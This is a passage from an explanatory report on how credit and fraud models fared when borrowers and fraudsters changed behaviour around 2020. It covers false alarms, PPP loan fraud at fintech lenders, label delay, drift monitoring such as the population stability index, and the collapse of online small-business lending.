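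On 27 March 2025 the judge certified the case as a class action, so the shareholders can pursue their claims as a group. This ruling didn't decide who was right either. Price (2025), in *Upstart Investors Land Class Cert. In Insider Selling Suit*, says the claims include an alleged $2.7 billion scheme in which insiders sold stock.

In September 2025 the judge allowed an amended complaint that brought Third Point back into the case, and Third Point again asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. As of Upstart's August 2026 filing, the court had not scheduled a hearing on that request. Upstart says the remaining claims are without merit. Several related suits, brought by shareholders against Upstart's directors on the company's behalf, have been on hold while the main case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that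 another shareholder sued in April 2026 with nearly the opposite complaint, that a newer version of the model had been too cautious.

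## Fraud models when customers and criminals both changed their behaviour

Unlike most people who default on a loan, fraudsters plan what they do and look for whatever a bank's checks miss. In spring 2020 honest customers changed their habits too, moving their shopping online and buying things they had never bought before, which could make their purchases look fraudulent. Meanwhile, many criminals turned to the new government relief programmes, where lenders had no past frauds to learn from.

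### How the two kinds of model work

A transaction-fraud model scores a payment while the customer waits. *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for merchants by the payments company Stripe, describes a model that weighs hundreds of facts about each payment in real time. Models of this kind use details of the payment itself, such as the amount and currency, and compare it with the card's recent history, such as the average amount spent or the time since the last purchase. If the score passes a threshold, the bank or payments firm declines the payment, asks for proof of identity or sends the case to an analyst.

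An application-fraud model checks a loan form against other records. The applicant is usually new to the lender, so the model has no personal history to compare with and relies on typical features of honest applications, such as wages that are plausible for the trade.

Both kinds of fraud model rely on an estimate of what is normal. A pattern gets a high score when it is much more common among frauds than among honest customers, so the score can become wrong if either group changes. Lucas and Jurgovsky's *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) points out that this happens in ordinary times, because cardholders' buying habits vary with the seasons and fraudsters adapt. Behaviour changed much faster in the pandemic. According to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, an extract from an *MIT Technology Review* article, COVID-19-related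 products filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week.

### More false alarms from the same threshold

Suppose a bank handles a million honest card payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones a day. Its model wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments at shops the customer has used before, and 2% of honest first purchases at an online shop. The share of honest payments that are first purchases online rises from 5% before a lockdown to 25% during it.

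| | Before | During lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments at familiar shops | 950,000 | 750,000 |
| Honest first purchases online | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| False alarms | 1,950 | 5,750 |
| Frauds caught, out of 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 24% | 9% |

False alarms nearly triple, even though the model, the threshold and the criminals' behaviour have not changed. If half the frauds are first purchases online, the chance that such a purchase is fraudulent has dropped from about 1% to 0.2%, but the model still scores it as a 1% risk. This is concept drift caused entirely by a change in honest customers' behaviour.

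The false alarms can also lead to missed fraud. Analysts who could just keep up with the 2,550 alerts of a normal day could now review only 40% of each day's alerts. The bank can leave the rest unread or raise the threshold, but either way it misses more fraud. Refitting the model on recent payments would be better.

### What payments firms reported, and one French bank's data

People in the industry described this problem at the time. WatersTechnology's trade-press article *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* reported that machine-learning systems were producing false positives while banks saw a sharp rise in fraud. According to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to financial companies, revised its models because surges in demand for things like power tools and gardening supplies used to trigger alerts. Featurespace made the change within about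 two months of the first lockdowns in Europe and America.

In April 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that another vendor, Feedzai, was answering shifts in consumer behaviour by retraining on new data. But Feedzai maintained on its own website that its models weren't failing, because they compare customers with their own past behaviour rather than with a general group. This is partly plausible, since a customer's profile can absorb a new habit within weeks even if nobody retrains the model. But it wouldn't help much in the first days of a lockdown, when millions of people changed their behaviour at once.

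Stripe advertised in 2021 that it could retrain its models every day. All these firms were selling fraud detection, and their descriptions of their own products can't establish how many honest payments those products blocked. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* suggests, reasonably but without measuring it, that false alarms may have affected poorer customers most, because they had been more likely to pay cash in shops and so were newer to buying online.

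Better evidence comes from *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023), which used two datasets of online card payments from a major French bank, one from 2018–2019 and the other from 2020–2021. For each of two countries, the researchers trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on three quarters of the earlier data, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the later data.

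They set the threshold so that the model flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds. At that threshold, their accuracy measure, the F1 score, equals the share of frauds caught, and the table presents it as that share.

| | AUC, earlier data | AUC, later data | Caught per 1,000 frauds, earlier | Caught per 1,000 frauds, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.900 | 0.665 | 215 | 7 |
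| Country B | 0.935 | 0.755 | 172 | 5 |

The model became almost useless at that threshold. Its AUC also fell far more than that of LendingClub's grades, which dropped only slightly in the pandemic, so here the ranking itself failed.

It is unclear how much of this the pandemic caused. Fraudsters had two years to change tactics regardless, and the bank's records came as two separate datasets, so differences in how they were compiled may also have hurt the model. The researchers also used LightGBM's default settings and never retrained the model. The result shows what can happen to a model that isn't updated through such a period. A bank that refitted its model every month would presumably have done much better.

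Thimonier and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from honest payments and flag whatever looks different. In theory, these should cope well with new kinds of fraud if honest behaviour stays the same, but in 2020 it changed. The AUC of one detector, which scores a payment by its distance from similar past ones, fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in country A and in country B from 0.66 to 0.49, which is about the same as guessing. The AUC of a simpler detector, ECOD, barely changed, but it had started at only 0.62 in country A and 0.54 in country B.

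### Suspicious loans in the Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) was one of the largest new targets for criminals. Between April 2020 and May 2021, it lent $793 billion to small American businesses through private lenders. The government guaranteed the loans in full and forgave them if the business spent the money on wages and other approved costs. Lenders didn't check whether a borrower could repay, so credit models had no role, and what mattered was whether the business and its employees were real. Lenders had to confirm the payroll figure and their receipt of the borrower's declarations and payroll documents, and follow the usual rules against money laundering.

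Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the public loan records for four main warning signs:

- a company that doesn't appear in state business registers, or wasn't operating when the rules required
- several loans to businesses at one residential address
- pay per employee far above the norm for the industry and area
- a number of jobs very different from the number the borrower gave to another relief programme

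The last sign works because applicants could gain by telling each programme a different lie. Some borrowers claimed ten employees when applying for the other programme's grants but listed only themselves when applying for a PPP loan, where a high salary for one person was enough to reach the maximum.

None of these signs proves fraud, so the researchers looked for other patterns that should accompany it. Flagged loans were more common at round amounts and where pay was near $100,000, the maximum a loan could cover. Borrowers with flagged loans were more likely to have a felony record. In some counties, an industry had more loans than the census had businesses in that industry. Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, told Congress about 938 loans for crop farming in downtown Chicago, all for $20,000.

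The first version of the study counted 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion. By the time of the testimony, the researchers had lowered this to 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion, although they had added more loans to the data. The total is sensitive to how questionable loans are defined, and a looser definition gave $117.3 billion.

The difference between lenders is harder to dismiss. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that 12% of all loans and 23% of fintech loans had at least one of the signs of fraud. Fintechs made about a third of the loans, so the rate for traditional lenders must have been around 7%. Griffin also told Congress that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent as those from traditional lenders. This larger ratio seems to count only loans where a second sign backed up the first. The 2021 version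 gave a ratio of 4.7 for such loans.

### Objections to the comparison

The industry's main reply was that fintechs served people banks had ignored. Future Nexus, a fintech news site, cited Federal Reserve findings that one in four Black-owned businesses applied through a fintech, and that more than 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% of fintechs'. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, likewise describe fintechs as accustomed to serving customers with no banking relationship, but add that this lending had high rates of fraud.

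This objection matters for judging the models because fintechs scoring strangers had a harder task than banks lending to existing clients. A bank had already checked its client's identity and could see payroll leaving the account. Anyone with a fake business also had good reason to apply where nobody knew them. Griffin and colleagues found that the gap persisted among borrowers of the same type and after they adjusted for many loan and borrower characteristics, but they couldn't tell from public data whether the lender already knew the applicant. Square and Intuit, two fintechs with large existing customer bases, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, which fits the idea that knowing the customer explains much of the gap.

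Others argued that some fraud had to be accepted to get money out quickly, which might excuse April 2020 but is a weak defence for a year later. The published version of *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) reports that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times the level at the start of the programme. In the last month, 25% of fintech loans had a warning sign. Griffin has a professional interest in the subject because he runs a firm that investigates financial fraud, but the loan records are public and others can repeat the count.

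### Weak detection or weak reasons to detect

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained internal messages from several lenders and fintechs and published its staff report in December 2022. Some of the problems it found were failures of detection. At Kabbage, an online small-business lender, a fraud ring's forged tax forms passed every automated screen, even though they were all for identical loan amounts. The banks receiving the money caught the fraud. Kabbage analysts also complained that the screening software had cleared odd-looking documents.

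In other cases the software worked, but Kabbage approved the loan anyway. One application was for a strawberry farm at the home of a bank president, who denied owning one. A background check couldn't verify the farm's name, address, phone number or tax number, but the file was marked "Verified". As fraud increased, Kabbage cut the staff who reviewed suspicious cases from 84 to 42, and a manager reminded the team that "the risk here is not ours".

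Blueacorn, a company founded in 2020 to process PPP applications, received more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million on preventing fraud. Former reviewers said managers told them to spend less than 30 seconds on each application. A better fraud model would have made little difference at a company run this way.

Lenders' incentives explain a lot. If a lender earns a $2,500 fee on a $20,000 loan and loses the $20,000 if the borrower is a fraud, it should approve the loan only when the probability of fraud is below 12.5%. If the government covers the loss, the lender makes money at any probability, so even a perfect fraud score gives it no financial reason to refuse. A rule change in December 2020 made this worse by raising the fee on small loans from 5% of the amount to 50%, up to $2,500. The fee on a $5,000 loan went from $250 to $2,500, and lenders earned nothing for applications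 they rejected.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts most of the blame on Congress and the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme. The agency told lenders that a minimal review of borrowers' calculations would be reasonable and promised to "hold harmless" those that relied on borrowers' documents when forgiving loans. This is a good explanation for the high overall level of fraud, but it can't explain why some lenders did much better than others under the same rules.

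Bluevine, another fintech, strengthened its fraud checks after its partner bank pressed it to. Criminals had singled it out in the first months. It rejected one applicant for falsified bank statements, then a week later approved an $841,000 loan for the same business from the same internet address. The partner, Celtic Bank, which had its own legal duties to prevent fraud, tracked the cases and pushed for new software and more manual review. Bluevine estimated that the new checks would have caught 78% of the frauds it had already approved. Celtic later put the fraudulent share of the money lent at 8.54% for first loans and 0.08% for repeat loans.

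Both figures overstate how well the new checks worked. Bluevine chose the checks after seeing the frauds it tested them on, and the repeat borrowers had already passed one screening. Celtic also made its estimate in April 2021, when many frauds on the newer loans had probably not yet been discovered. Still, the number of confirmed frauds in Celtic's loans fell steeply once the checks began in June 2020, only about two months into the programme.

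On this evidence, weak checks and poor incentives probably caused more of the damage than weak models did. Griffin and colleagues found many of the suspicious loans with public registers and simple arithmetic, which any lender could have used. The investigation provides less evidence about machine learning, because so many of the failures involved forged documents, hurried reviewers and warnings that managers overrode.

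Few of the suspicious loans led to a prosecution. By October 2022, federal prosecutors had charged about 1,850 people in some 1,200 cases involving losses of about $1.6 billion, a fortieth of what Griffin and colleagues had flagged. JD Supra reports that the Justice Department had also reached its first settlement with a PPP lender under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Griffin testified that the government was forgiving more than 90% of the suspicious loans. A forgiven loan looks like a success in the records, so a model trained on PPP outcomes would learn from many frauds labelled as honest businesses.

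### Research on shifting fraud data since 2025

Newer studies suggest that large changes in the data don't always harm a fraud model. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared the first and second halves of a public dataset of 590,000 transactions and found statistically significant changes in 190 of the 428 input variables. Even trivial changes are statistically significant in a dataset that large, and accuracy didn't consistently fall. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the inputs and the fraud rate changed but the relationship between the inputs and fraud did not detectably change.

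Fraud teams nevertheless monitor changes in the model's inputs, because they can do so without waiting to learn which payments were fraudulent. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), measures of input change correlate only weakly with actual losses in accuracy. The same alarm can also come from a change in customers, which may call for retraining, or from a broken data feed, which needs repair. Retraining on the broken data would make the model worse.

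Some researchers have tried to build models that cope better with such changes. *ChequeMark* (2026) combines several types of model to detect fraudulent business deposits. In a stress test, the researchers raised the share of clients with accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7%, and the combination lost accuracy more gradually than the individual models. The test resembles the rush of new online customers in 2020, but it doesn't cover changes in criminals' behaviour, since adding newer accounts doesn't introduce a new kind of fraud. Thimonier and colleagues were less hopeful about combining models, because in their data LightGBM had already caught 89% of the frauds that ECOD found.

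Some models judge a payment partly by the network of accounts around it, but this extra information can also become outdated. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) tested such models on Bitcoin transactions in the order they occurred. It argues that connections that once identified criminals can mislead a model after a shutdown or policy change breaks up the network.

Frequent retraining, the remedy vendors offered in 2020, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model refitted only on the latest data loses the ability to detect older tactics missing from that data. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), a review, found little research on how to prevent this in fraud detection. A bank that refitted its model only on lockdown payments would have had few examples of in-store fraud to train it on before shops reopened.

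## How long it took to notice

Retraining a model on recent data helps only once a lender knows the outcomes of its recent decisions. The wait for those outcomes, called the label delay, is 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. The credit figure is the time until the loan matures. A lender can usually tell that something is wrong before then, but how much earlier depends on how many loans it makes.

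### A doubled default rate in one month's loans

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans in January. Normally about three borrowers a month stop paying for good, so about 11% default by the end. The lender counts a default once a payment is 90 days late. The first payment is due in February, so the first defaults appear in May, four months after the loans were made.

Suppose the January borrowers are twice as risky as usual, so six stop paying each month. Because default counts vary by chance, the lender raises an alarm only when a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time at the normal rate.

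| Months after lending | Defaults expected normally | Defaults expected at double the rate | Defaults needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15% |
| 6 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 53% |
| 8 | 15 | 30 | 26 | 79% |
| 10 | 21 | 42 | 33 | 93% |

The lender has to wait ten months for a better than 90% chance of noticing, and it keeps lending with the same model in the meantime. A lender that makes 10,000 loans a month would almost certainly notice after four months, the earliest a default can appear. One that makes 200 a month would need about three years, when the loans are near the end of their terms.

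The example is optimistic in one respect, because most defaulters pay for a while first. If the number who stop paying each month builds up evenly over the first year, the lender with 1,000 loans needs about 15 months to notice the problem. But lenders can find a problem sooner by combining several months of loans, and a shock like a lockdown is visible sooner because it affects old loans as well as new ones. An error that affects only new loans, such as approving people because of inflated credit scores, takes longer to find.

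### New loans look safer than they are

While a lender waits to learn which new loans will default, its own data can mislead it, because most of the borrowers who will eventually default haven't done so yet. If the lender counts them as repayers, it will think its latest loans are unusually good.

In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) used 4.2 million US mortgages made from 1999 to 2019 to measure how incomplete outcomes affect default models. For the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained models using only the outcomes known by then. The predicted default rates for the six youngest vintages were much too low, with a median error of 66% in the 2006–2012 tests and 59% in the 2013–2018 tests. Training only on older loans, whose outcomes were nearly complete, produced even larger errors, 78% and 116%, because default rates had changed so much in the meantime.

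A simple correction uses the timing of defaults on older loans. If 40% of a vintage's eventual defaults usually occur within two years, and 2% of a new vintage has defaulted after two years, its estimated lifetime default rate is 5%. Such corrections cut the error by more than half after 2012, but only by 18% to 42% during the housing crisis. They assume that defaults occur at the same pace as before. In one calculation by Yin and colleagues, a vintage whose defaults came 30% faster than usual appeared 19% riskier over seven years than it was.

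The same problem affects software that looks for drift. ADWIN, a widely used program, raises an alarm when recent data differ from older data. On the uncorrected mortgage outcomes, it raised 15 false alarms that the default rate had fallen. Correcting the outcomes reduced these to between two and four, but ADWIN then missed more real changes. Another program, Page–Hinkley, detected the 2005–2008 rise in defaults a year sooner with one version of the correction. More data doesn't solve the problem, because it only strengthens the evidence that the newest loans differ from the others, and that difference may just be their age.

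Counting only loans that have ended, as Shoeibi and colleagues did with LendingClub loans, can produce the opposite error by making new loans look riskier than they are.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that drift detectors work only on confirmed cases, which leave out the applicants a lender rejected. If a model starts turning away good borrowers, the lender's repayment records will never show it.

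### Faster signals are weaker

Early missed payments are the closest substitute for defaults. A borrower who misses the first payment is 30 days late only two months after taking out the loan. If 20 of the 1,000 January borrowers would normally be late at that point and the number doubles to 40, the lender has about a 90% chance of noticing the change, eight months sooner than by waiting for defaults. But many late borrowers catch up, so defaults may not double even if early missed payments do. In 2020, payment pauses also kept many struggling borrowers from being recorded as late.

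Card fraud comes to light sooner because cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that treats a card payment as honest if the customer hasn't objected within several days. Solozobov's longer range allows time for the bank to settle the dispute. But disputes reveal only the frauds a model missed, not the honest payments it blocked, which were the main complaint about fraud models in spring 2020. Disputes are also little help with loan fraud that uses an invented borrower, because there is no victim to complain.

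Some monitoring software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities, without any outcomes. If the model gives each of 100 applicants a 5% chance of default, the software assumes that five will default and calculates accuracy on that basis. A lender most needs the estimate when the relationship between applicants' characteristics and their outcomes changes, but the method is then circular because it relies on the probabilities it is meant to check. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the estimates are typically too high in that situation.

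### The population stability index

The quickest signal is a change in the applicants themselves, which a lender can measure the day they apply. The usual measure is the population stability index. The lender sorts applicants into $k$ groups, for instance by income or by the model's own score, and compares the share in each group now, $P_j$, with the share in the training data, $q_j$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

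The index is zero if the shares haven't changed. In the example below, it adds up to 0.21.

| Income group | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 50% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| High | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |

Under a rule of thumb from 1994, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 (which includes this lender's) calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the lender should rebuild the model.

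A lender that investigates a stability alarm may find nothing wrong. It may have advertised to people on lower incomes, whose defaults the model predicts as accurately as before. That would be ordinary covariate shift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes another possible cause. If a new credit provider checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every file gains an extra enquiry, but nobody becomes more likely to default. The alarm would still be useful, because a model that penalises enquiries would now score these people too harshly, but it wouldn't be a warning of higher losses.

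More seriously, concept drift needn't move the index at all. If the income shares stay at 30%, 40% and 30% while everyone's risk of default doubles, the index is zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention scorecards for collecting overdue debts, which can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates leave borrowers less able to pay. The same could have happened to many lenders in 2022. An index calculated from credit files also couldn't have picked up the federal student-loan payments that went unreported for a year from October 2023.

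Solozobov tested the index on 1.37 million LendingClub loans, using a logistic regression trained on loans from 2008. In one experiment, he switched the recorded outcomes of 3% to 25% of the loans in each later year and changed nothing else. The index didn't change in any year, because its formula doesn't include outcomes. The experiment clearly shows how much damage the index can miss.

The original data also show how loosely the index follows defaults.

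| Year of loan | Index for borrowers' characteristics | Index for the model's scores | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 13% |
| 2010 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 2013 | 1.89 | 1.03 | 16% |
| 2015 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 20% |
| 2017 | 1.68 | 0.82 | 27% |

The index for borrowers' characteristics was already twice the rebuilding threshold in 2009, and it doubled the next year with no change in the default rate. Between 2013 and 2015, both indices fell while defaults rose. A real lender would have refitted its model several times over this period, and the default rate doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Still, anyone using the index as an early warning of losses would have received warnings almost constantly, and the warnings would have weakened as losses grew.

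The thresholds are also the same for any number of applicants. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated a portfolio with ten equal groups and an unchanged population. With only 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 by chance in 24% of simulations. When the true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of simulations with 50 borrowers and almost never with 500. The larger sample is more accurate, but a lender that acts only at 0.25 would do nothing about a real, moderate shift. A single small group can also dominate the total, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). A group that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds 0.21 to the index by itself.

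### Monitoring each part of a model on card data from 2003 to 2008

Using the outcomes better can shorten the delay. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022) tried this in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, with data on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. The models used ten facts about each customer to predict default within nine months of opening the account. About 1.8% of customers defaulted in that time.

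The score vector has nothing to do with credit scores. It measures how each new outcome would push the model's weights if the lender refitted the model. In a logistic regression, customer $i$'s contribution for a given variable is

$$(y_i-p_i)\,x_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $x_i$ is the customer's value for that variable. In the training data, these contributions average zero for every variable. If the average for new customers moves away from zero, the old weights no longer fit.

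This can reveal changes that don't affect the error rate. Suppose people with large mortgages start to default more often and people without mortgages less often. The number of wrong predictions could stay the same, but the average for mortgage balance would rise.

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005. They set the alarm limits using data from 2006, then monitored the models from January 2007 to August 2008. They combined the averages for all the variables into one number, weighted towards roughly the latest week of customers. For comparison, they tracked the share of customers each model misclassified.

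The score-vector monitor signalled consistently from about March 2007, and the error-based one from about January 2008, ten months later. Results were very similar for the neural network and the logistic regression. These dates already include the label delay, because each customer entered the data only on the day of default or after nine months without one. A lender running the score-vector monitor at the time could therefore have had the warning in about March 2007.

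The researchers also separated the effects of correlated variables. The model's constant term, which then reflected the default risk of customers with the same characteristics, was already drifting upwards from about June 2006. The unadjusted term, which amounts to comparing total actual and predicted defaults, showed no clear drift, so the simplest calibration check might have missed the change.

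Ten months is a large improvement, but it comes from one company's data, and the researchers knew that a crisis was coming. They measured the alarm's lead time from the stock market fall that began in December 2007, not from when card customers stopped repaying. The combined number can also rise when only the mix of applicants changes, so the alarm in March 2007 may not have been due to concept drift alone. The method also needs a model whose weights can change smoothly. Boosted trees don't work that way, so many lenders would have to adapt the method to use it.

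### What UK banks reported in August 2020

Few lenders have said publicly whether they noticed problems in the pandemic. The best evidence is a Bank of England survey of 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes the survey, and the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) summarises it.

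The survey didn't measure how much worse the models performed; banks could describe an effect only as small or large. The published results don't show whether the models handled loans, fraud, customer enquiries or something else, and the question covered "other data science" applications as well as machine learning. The 88% is for all the banks together, so the nine that reported problems could hold a much smaller share. Bholat and colleagues thought sharp movements in things like unemployment and mortgage payment pauses were the likely cause, and noted that banks had to recalibrate traditional models too.

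A borrower who took out a loan in late March 2020 and never paid would not have been 90 days late until late July, and many borrowers had payment holidays. So by August, banks had almost no data on whether loans made during lockdown would default. The banks that reported worse model performance were probably relying on signals that appear sooner than defaults, or thinking of models that don't predict defaults.

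### The dates in seven cases

The table combines this evidence with cases from earlier sections. It also includes Upstart's unusually strict lending in 2025, which Upstart (2025) attributed to its model's response to economic signals that rose in July and August. An empty cell means no date is publicly documented.

| Case | Conditions changed | First measurable sign | Operator said it knew | Outsiders knew |
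|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card company before the 2008 crisis | | March 2007 | | 2022 |
| Credit records in Brazil | March 2020 | End of May 2020 | | 2023 |
| Models at UK banks | March 2020 | | August 2020 | December 2020 |
| Featurespace's fraud models | March 2020 | | About May 2020 | |
| Bluevine's checks on PPP loans | April 2020 | | By June 2020 | December 2022 |
| Upstart's 2021 loans | September 2021 | Late 2021 | August 2022 | August 2022 |
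| Upstart's tightening in 2025 | July 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |

For Upstart's 2021 loans, the first date is when the extra unemployment benefits ended. For the card company and Brazilian cases, the date of the first sign is the earliest that someone could have measured the change. Researchers found both signs years later, and there is no evidence that the companies holding the data noticed at the time.

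The dates fit the expectation that fraud problems surface faster than credit problems. Featurespace and Bluevine both made changes within about two months, while Upstart took until about eleven months after the benefits ended to say most of its 2021 vintages would miss their targets. But three companies are too few to establish a rule, and a partner bank was pressing Bluevine to act.

Label delay also can't explain all of Upstart's eleven months. Upstart made more than 100,000 loans a month in 2021, so chance variation would have had little effect on its measured default rate. By the arithmetic above, a lender that size could confirm a doubled default rate in its October 2021 loans by February 2022. Upstart's defaults may have risen by less than that, or later in the loans' lives, but its staff probably saw the problem well before August.

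A company may notice a problem before disclosing it, so the disclosure date is only the latest date by which it knew. In the 2025 case, according to a shareholder complaint published by Rosen Law Firm (2026), Upstart acknowledged that it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative earlier in the quarter. If that's accurate, Upstart knew about at least part of the tightening months before investors did.

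None of these dates suggests that failures in learned models take longer to notice than failures in scorecards. With either kind of model, the lender has to wait for borrowers to miss payments, and in the card study the alarms came at about the same time for the neural network and the logistic regression. The cases are also a skewed sample, because lenders that fixed their models within weeks had little reason to announce it, and lenders that never noticed a problem could not report one.

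## Separating model error from funding and the wider economy

A lender with rising losses has to work out how much of the increase its model caused. A worse economy also raises losses, and lending can collapse because investors stop supplying money, even if every forecast is right. To measure the model's effect, one has to estimate what would have happened to the lender with a different model but the same applicants, funding and economy.

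The loss attributed to model error depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a lender makes $100 million of one-year loans, priced to break even if 5% of borrowers default, as its learned model predicts, but 10% do. With a 3% funding cost and nothing recovered after a default, it loses about $5.4 million. A perfect forecast would have avoided the whole loss. With a plain scorecard that predicted 6%, the lender would have charged slightly more and still lost about $4.4 million, so using the learned model instead of the scorecard cost it only about $1 million.

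Researchers cannot replay a lender's history under different conditions. The closest substitutes are cases where several lenders judged the same application, or where researchers scored the same loans in more than one way.

### American small-business lenders in March 2020

Ben-David and colleagues used records from a US platform that forwards small firms' loan applications to dozens of online lenders and doesn't price risk itself. The platform handled roughly 10% of US online small-business lending in 2019. Its records list applications, offers and completed loans separately, so the researchers could tell a fall in demand from a fall in supply.

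The number of applicants more than doubled, from 3,157 in March 2019 to 7,470 in March 2020, but the chance of getting an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during that month. By the last week, the number of funded loans was 80.3% lower than in February. Most of the fall came before Congress approved the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), and only four of the platform's lenders switched to making PPP loans.

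The applicants also looked more creditworthy than those of the year before. Their average credit score was 671, up from 652, and their average bank balance was 47% higher. A model that scored these applications as it had in January would probably have approved more of them. Instead, the chance of an offer fell by 34 percentage points between the start and end of March, or by 39 points after adjusting for the quality of applicants.

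One possible reason is caution, because lenders couldn't tell from three months of old bank statements whether a business was about to lose its customers. The other is a shortage of funds. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow against their existing loans or sell them to investors. When borrowers fall behind, those loans lose value, and a lender's debt contracts may stop it from borrowing more. Some securitisation trusts use borrowers' repayments to buy new loans, but if too many loans go bad, they must pay the money to their noteholders instead. By June 2020 this had happened in six small-business deals.

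A cautious lender should turn away the riskiest applicants first and charge the others more. Ben-David and colleagues found some signs of this. After 12 March the chance of an offer fell by about 18 percentage points more for restaurants than for other businesses, and a state lockdown reduced it by about 5 points. But these effects explain only a small part of the overall drop. Annual interest rates on offers averaged around 80% and hardly changed until the last week of March, when they rose by about 4 points.

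The chance of an offer fell by about the same proportion for applicants who would have had a good chance in January as for those who would have had a poor one. The typical lender accepted applications at its usual rate until it abruptly stopped. Lenders with the riskiest customers mostly stopped first, as one would expect if late payments had cut off their funding, although three of them continued into April.

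### Different decisions on the same application

The platform sent each application to an average of 5.5 lenders, so Ben-David and colleagues could compare lenders' decisions about the same business at the same time. This comparison removes any effect of changes in who was applying.

Suppose one lender specialises in risky borrowers and another in safer ones, and both receive an application from the same bakery. In normal times, the first lender is more likely to make an offer. If the pandemic only makes the bakery look riskier, both lenders should become less willing to lend, but the first should still be more likely to make an offer. If the first lender has run out of money, it will turn the bakery down however good the application is, so it will no longer be more likely than the second to make an offer.

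In January and February 2020, riskier lenders, those whose past borrowers had lower credit scores, were more likely than safer lenders to make an offer to a given applicant. After 12 March the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers got the same result when they classified lenders by the interest rates they had charged in 2019. Safer lenders did make offers to businesses that riskier lenders turned down, as the researchers describe, but on average the two groups became about equally likely to make an offer. Riskier lenders lost their lead but did not fall behind. The test probably understates the change, because lenders that had already left the platform no longer appear in the data.

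Ben-David and colleagues also considered whether lenders had stopped lending because they no longer trusted their models. They concede that such a lender would look just like one that had run out of money. The head of Fundera, another loan marketplace, said at the time that no model could predict whether a borrower would repay. The researchers argue that if distrust of models had been the cause, lenders used to safe borrowers would have stopped at least as quickly as lenders used to risky ones.

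This reply is only partly convincing. Lenders with risky customers saw late payments rise first, so they also had the best reason to stop trusting their forecasts. At OnDeck, one of the larger small-business lenders, the share of loans behind on payments rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% three months later. Its managers gave both explanations, saying that they had tightened lending because new applications carried more risk and that cash had become their top priority.

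Bond prices give firmer support to the funding explanation. One class of notes backed by loans from the online lender Kabbage traded slightly above 100 at the beginning of March, at about 6 in early April, and at 90 by mid-July. These prices are rough because there were few trades, but investors wouldn't have paid 90 in July if they had expected permanent losses on the scale implied by the April price.

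Banks are a useful comparison because savers tend to move money into them during a crisis. The lending platform Biz2Credit reported approval rates for small-business applications by type of lender.

| Lender | March 2019 | March 2020 | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 27.3% | 15.4% | 44% |
| Small banks | 49.4% | 38.9% | 21% |
| Institutional lenders | 65.2% | 41.2% | 37% |
| Alternative lenders | 57.3% | 30.4% | 47% |

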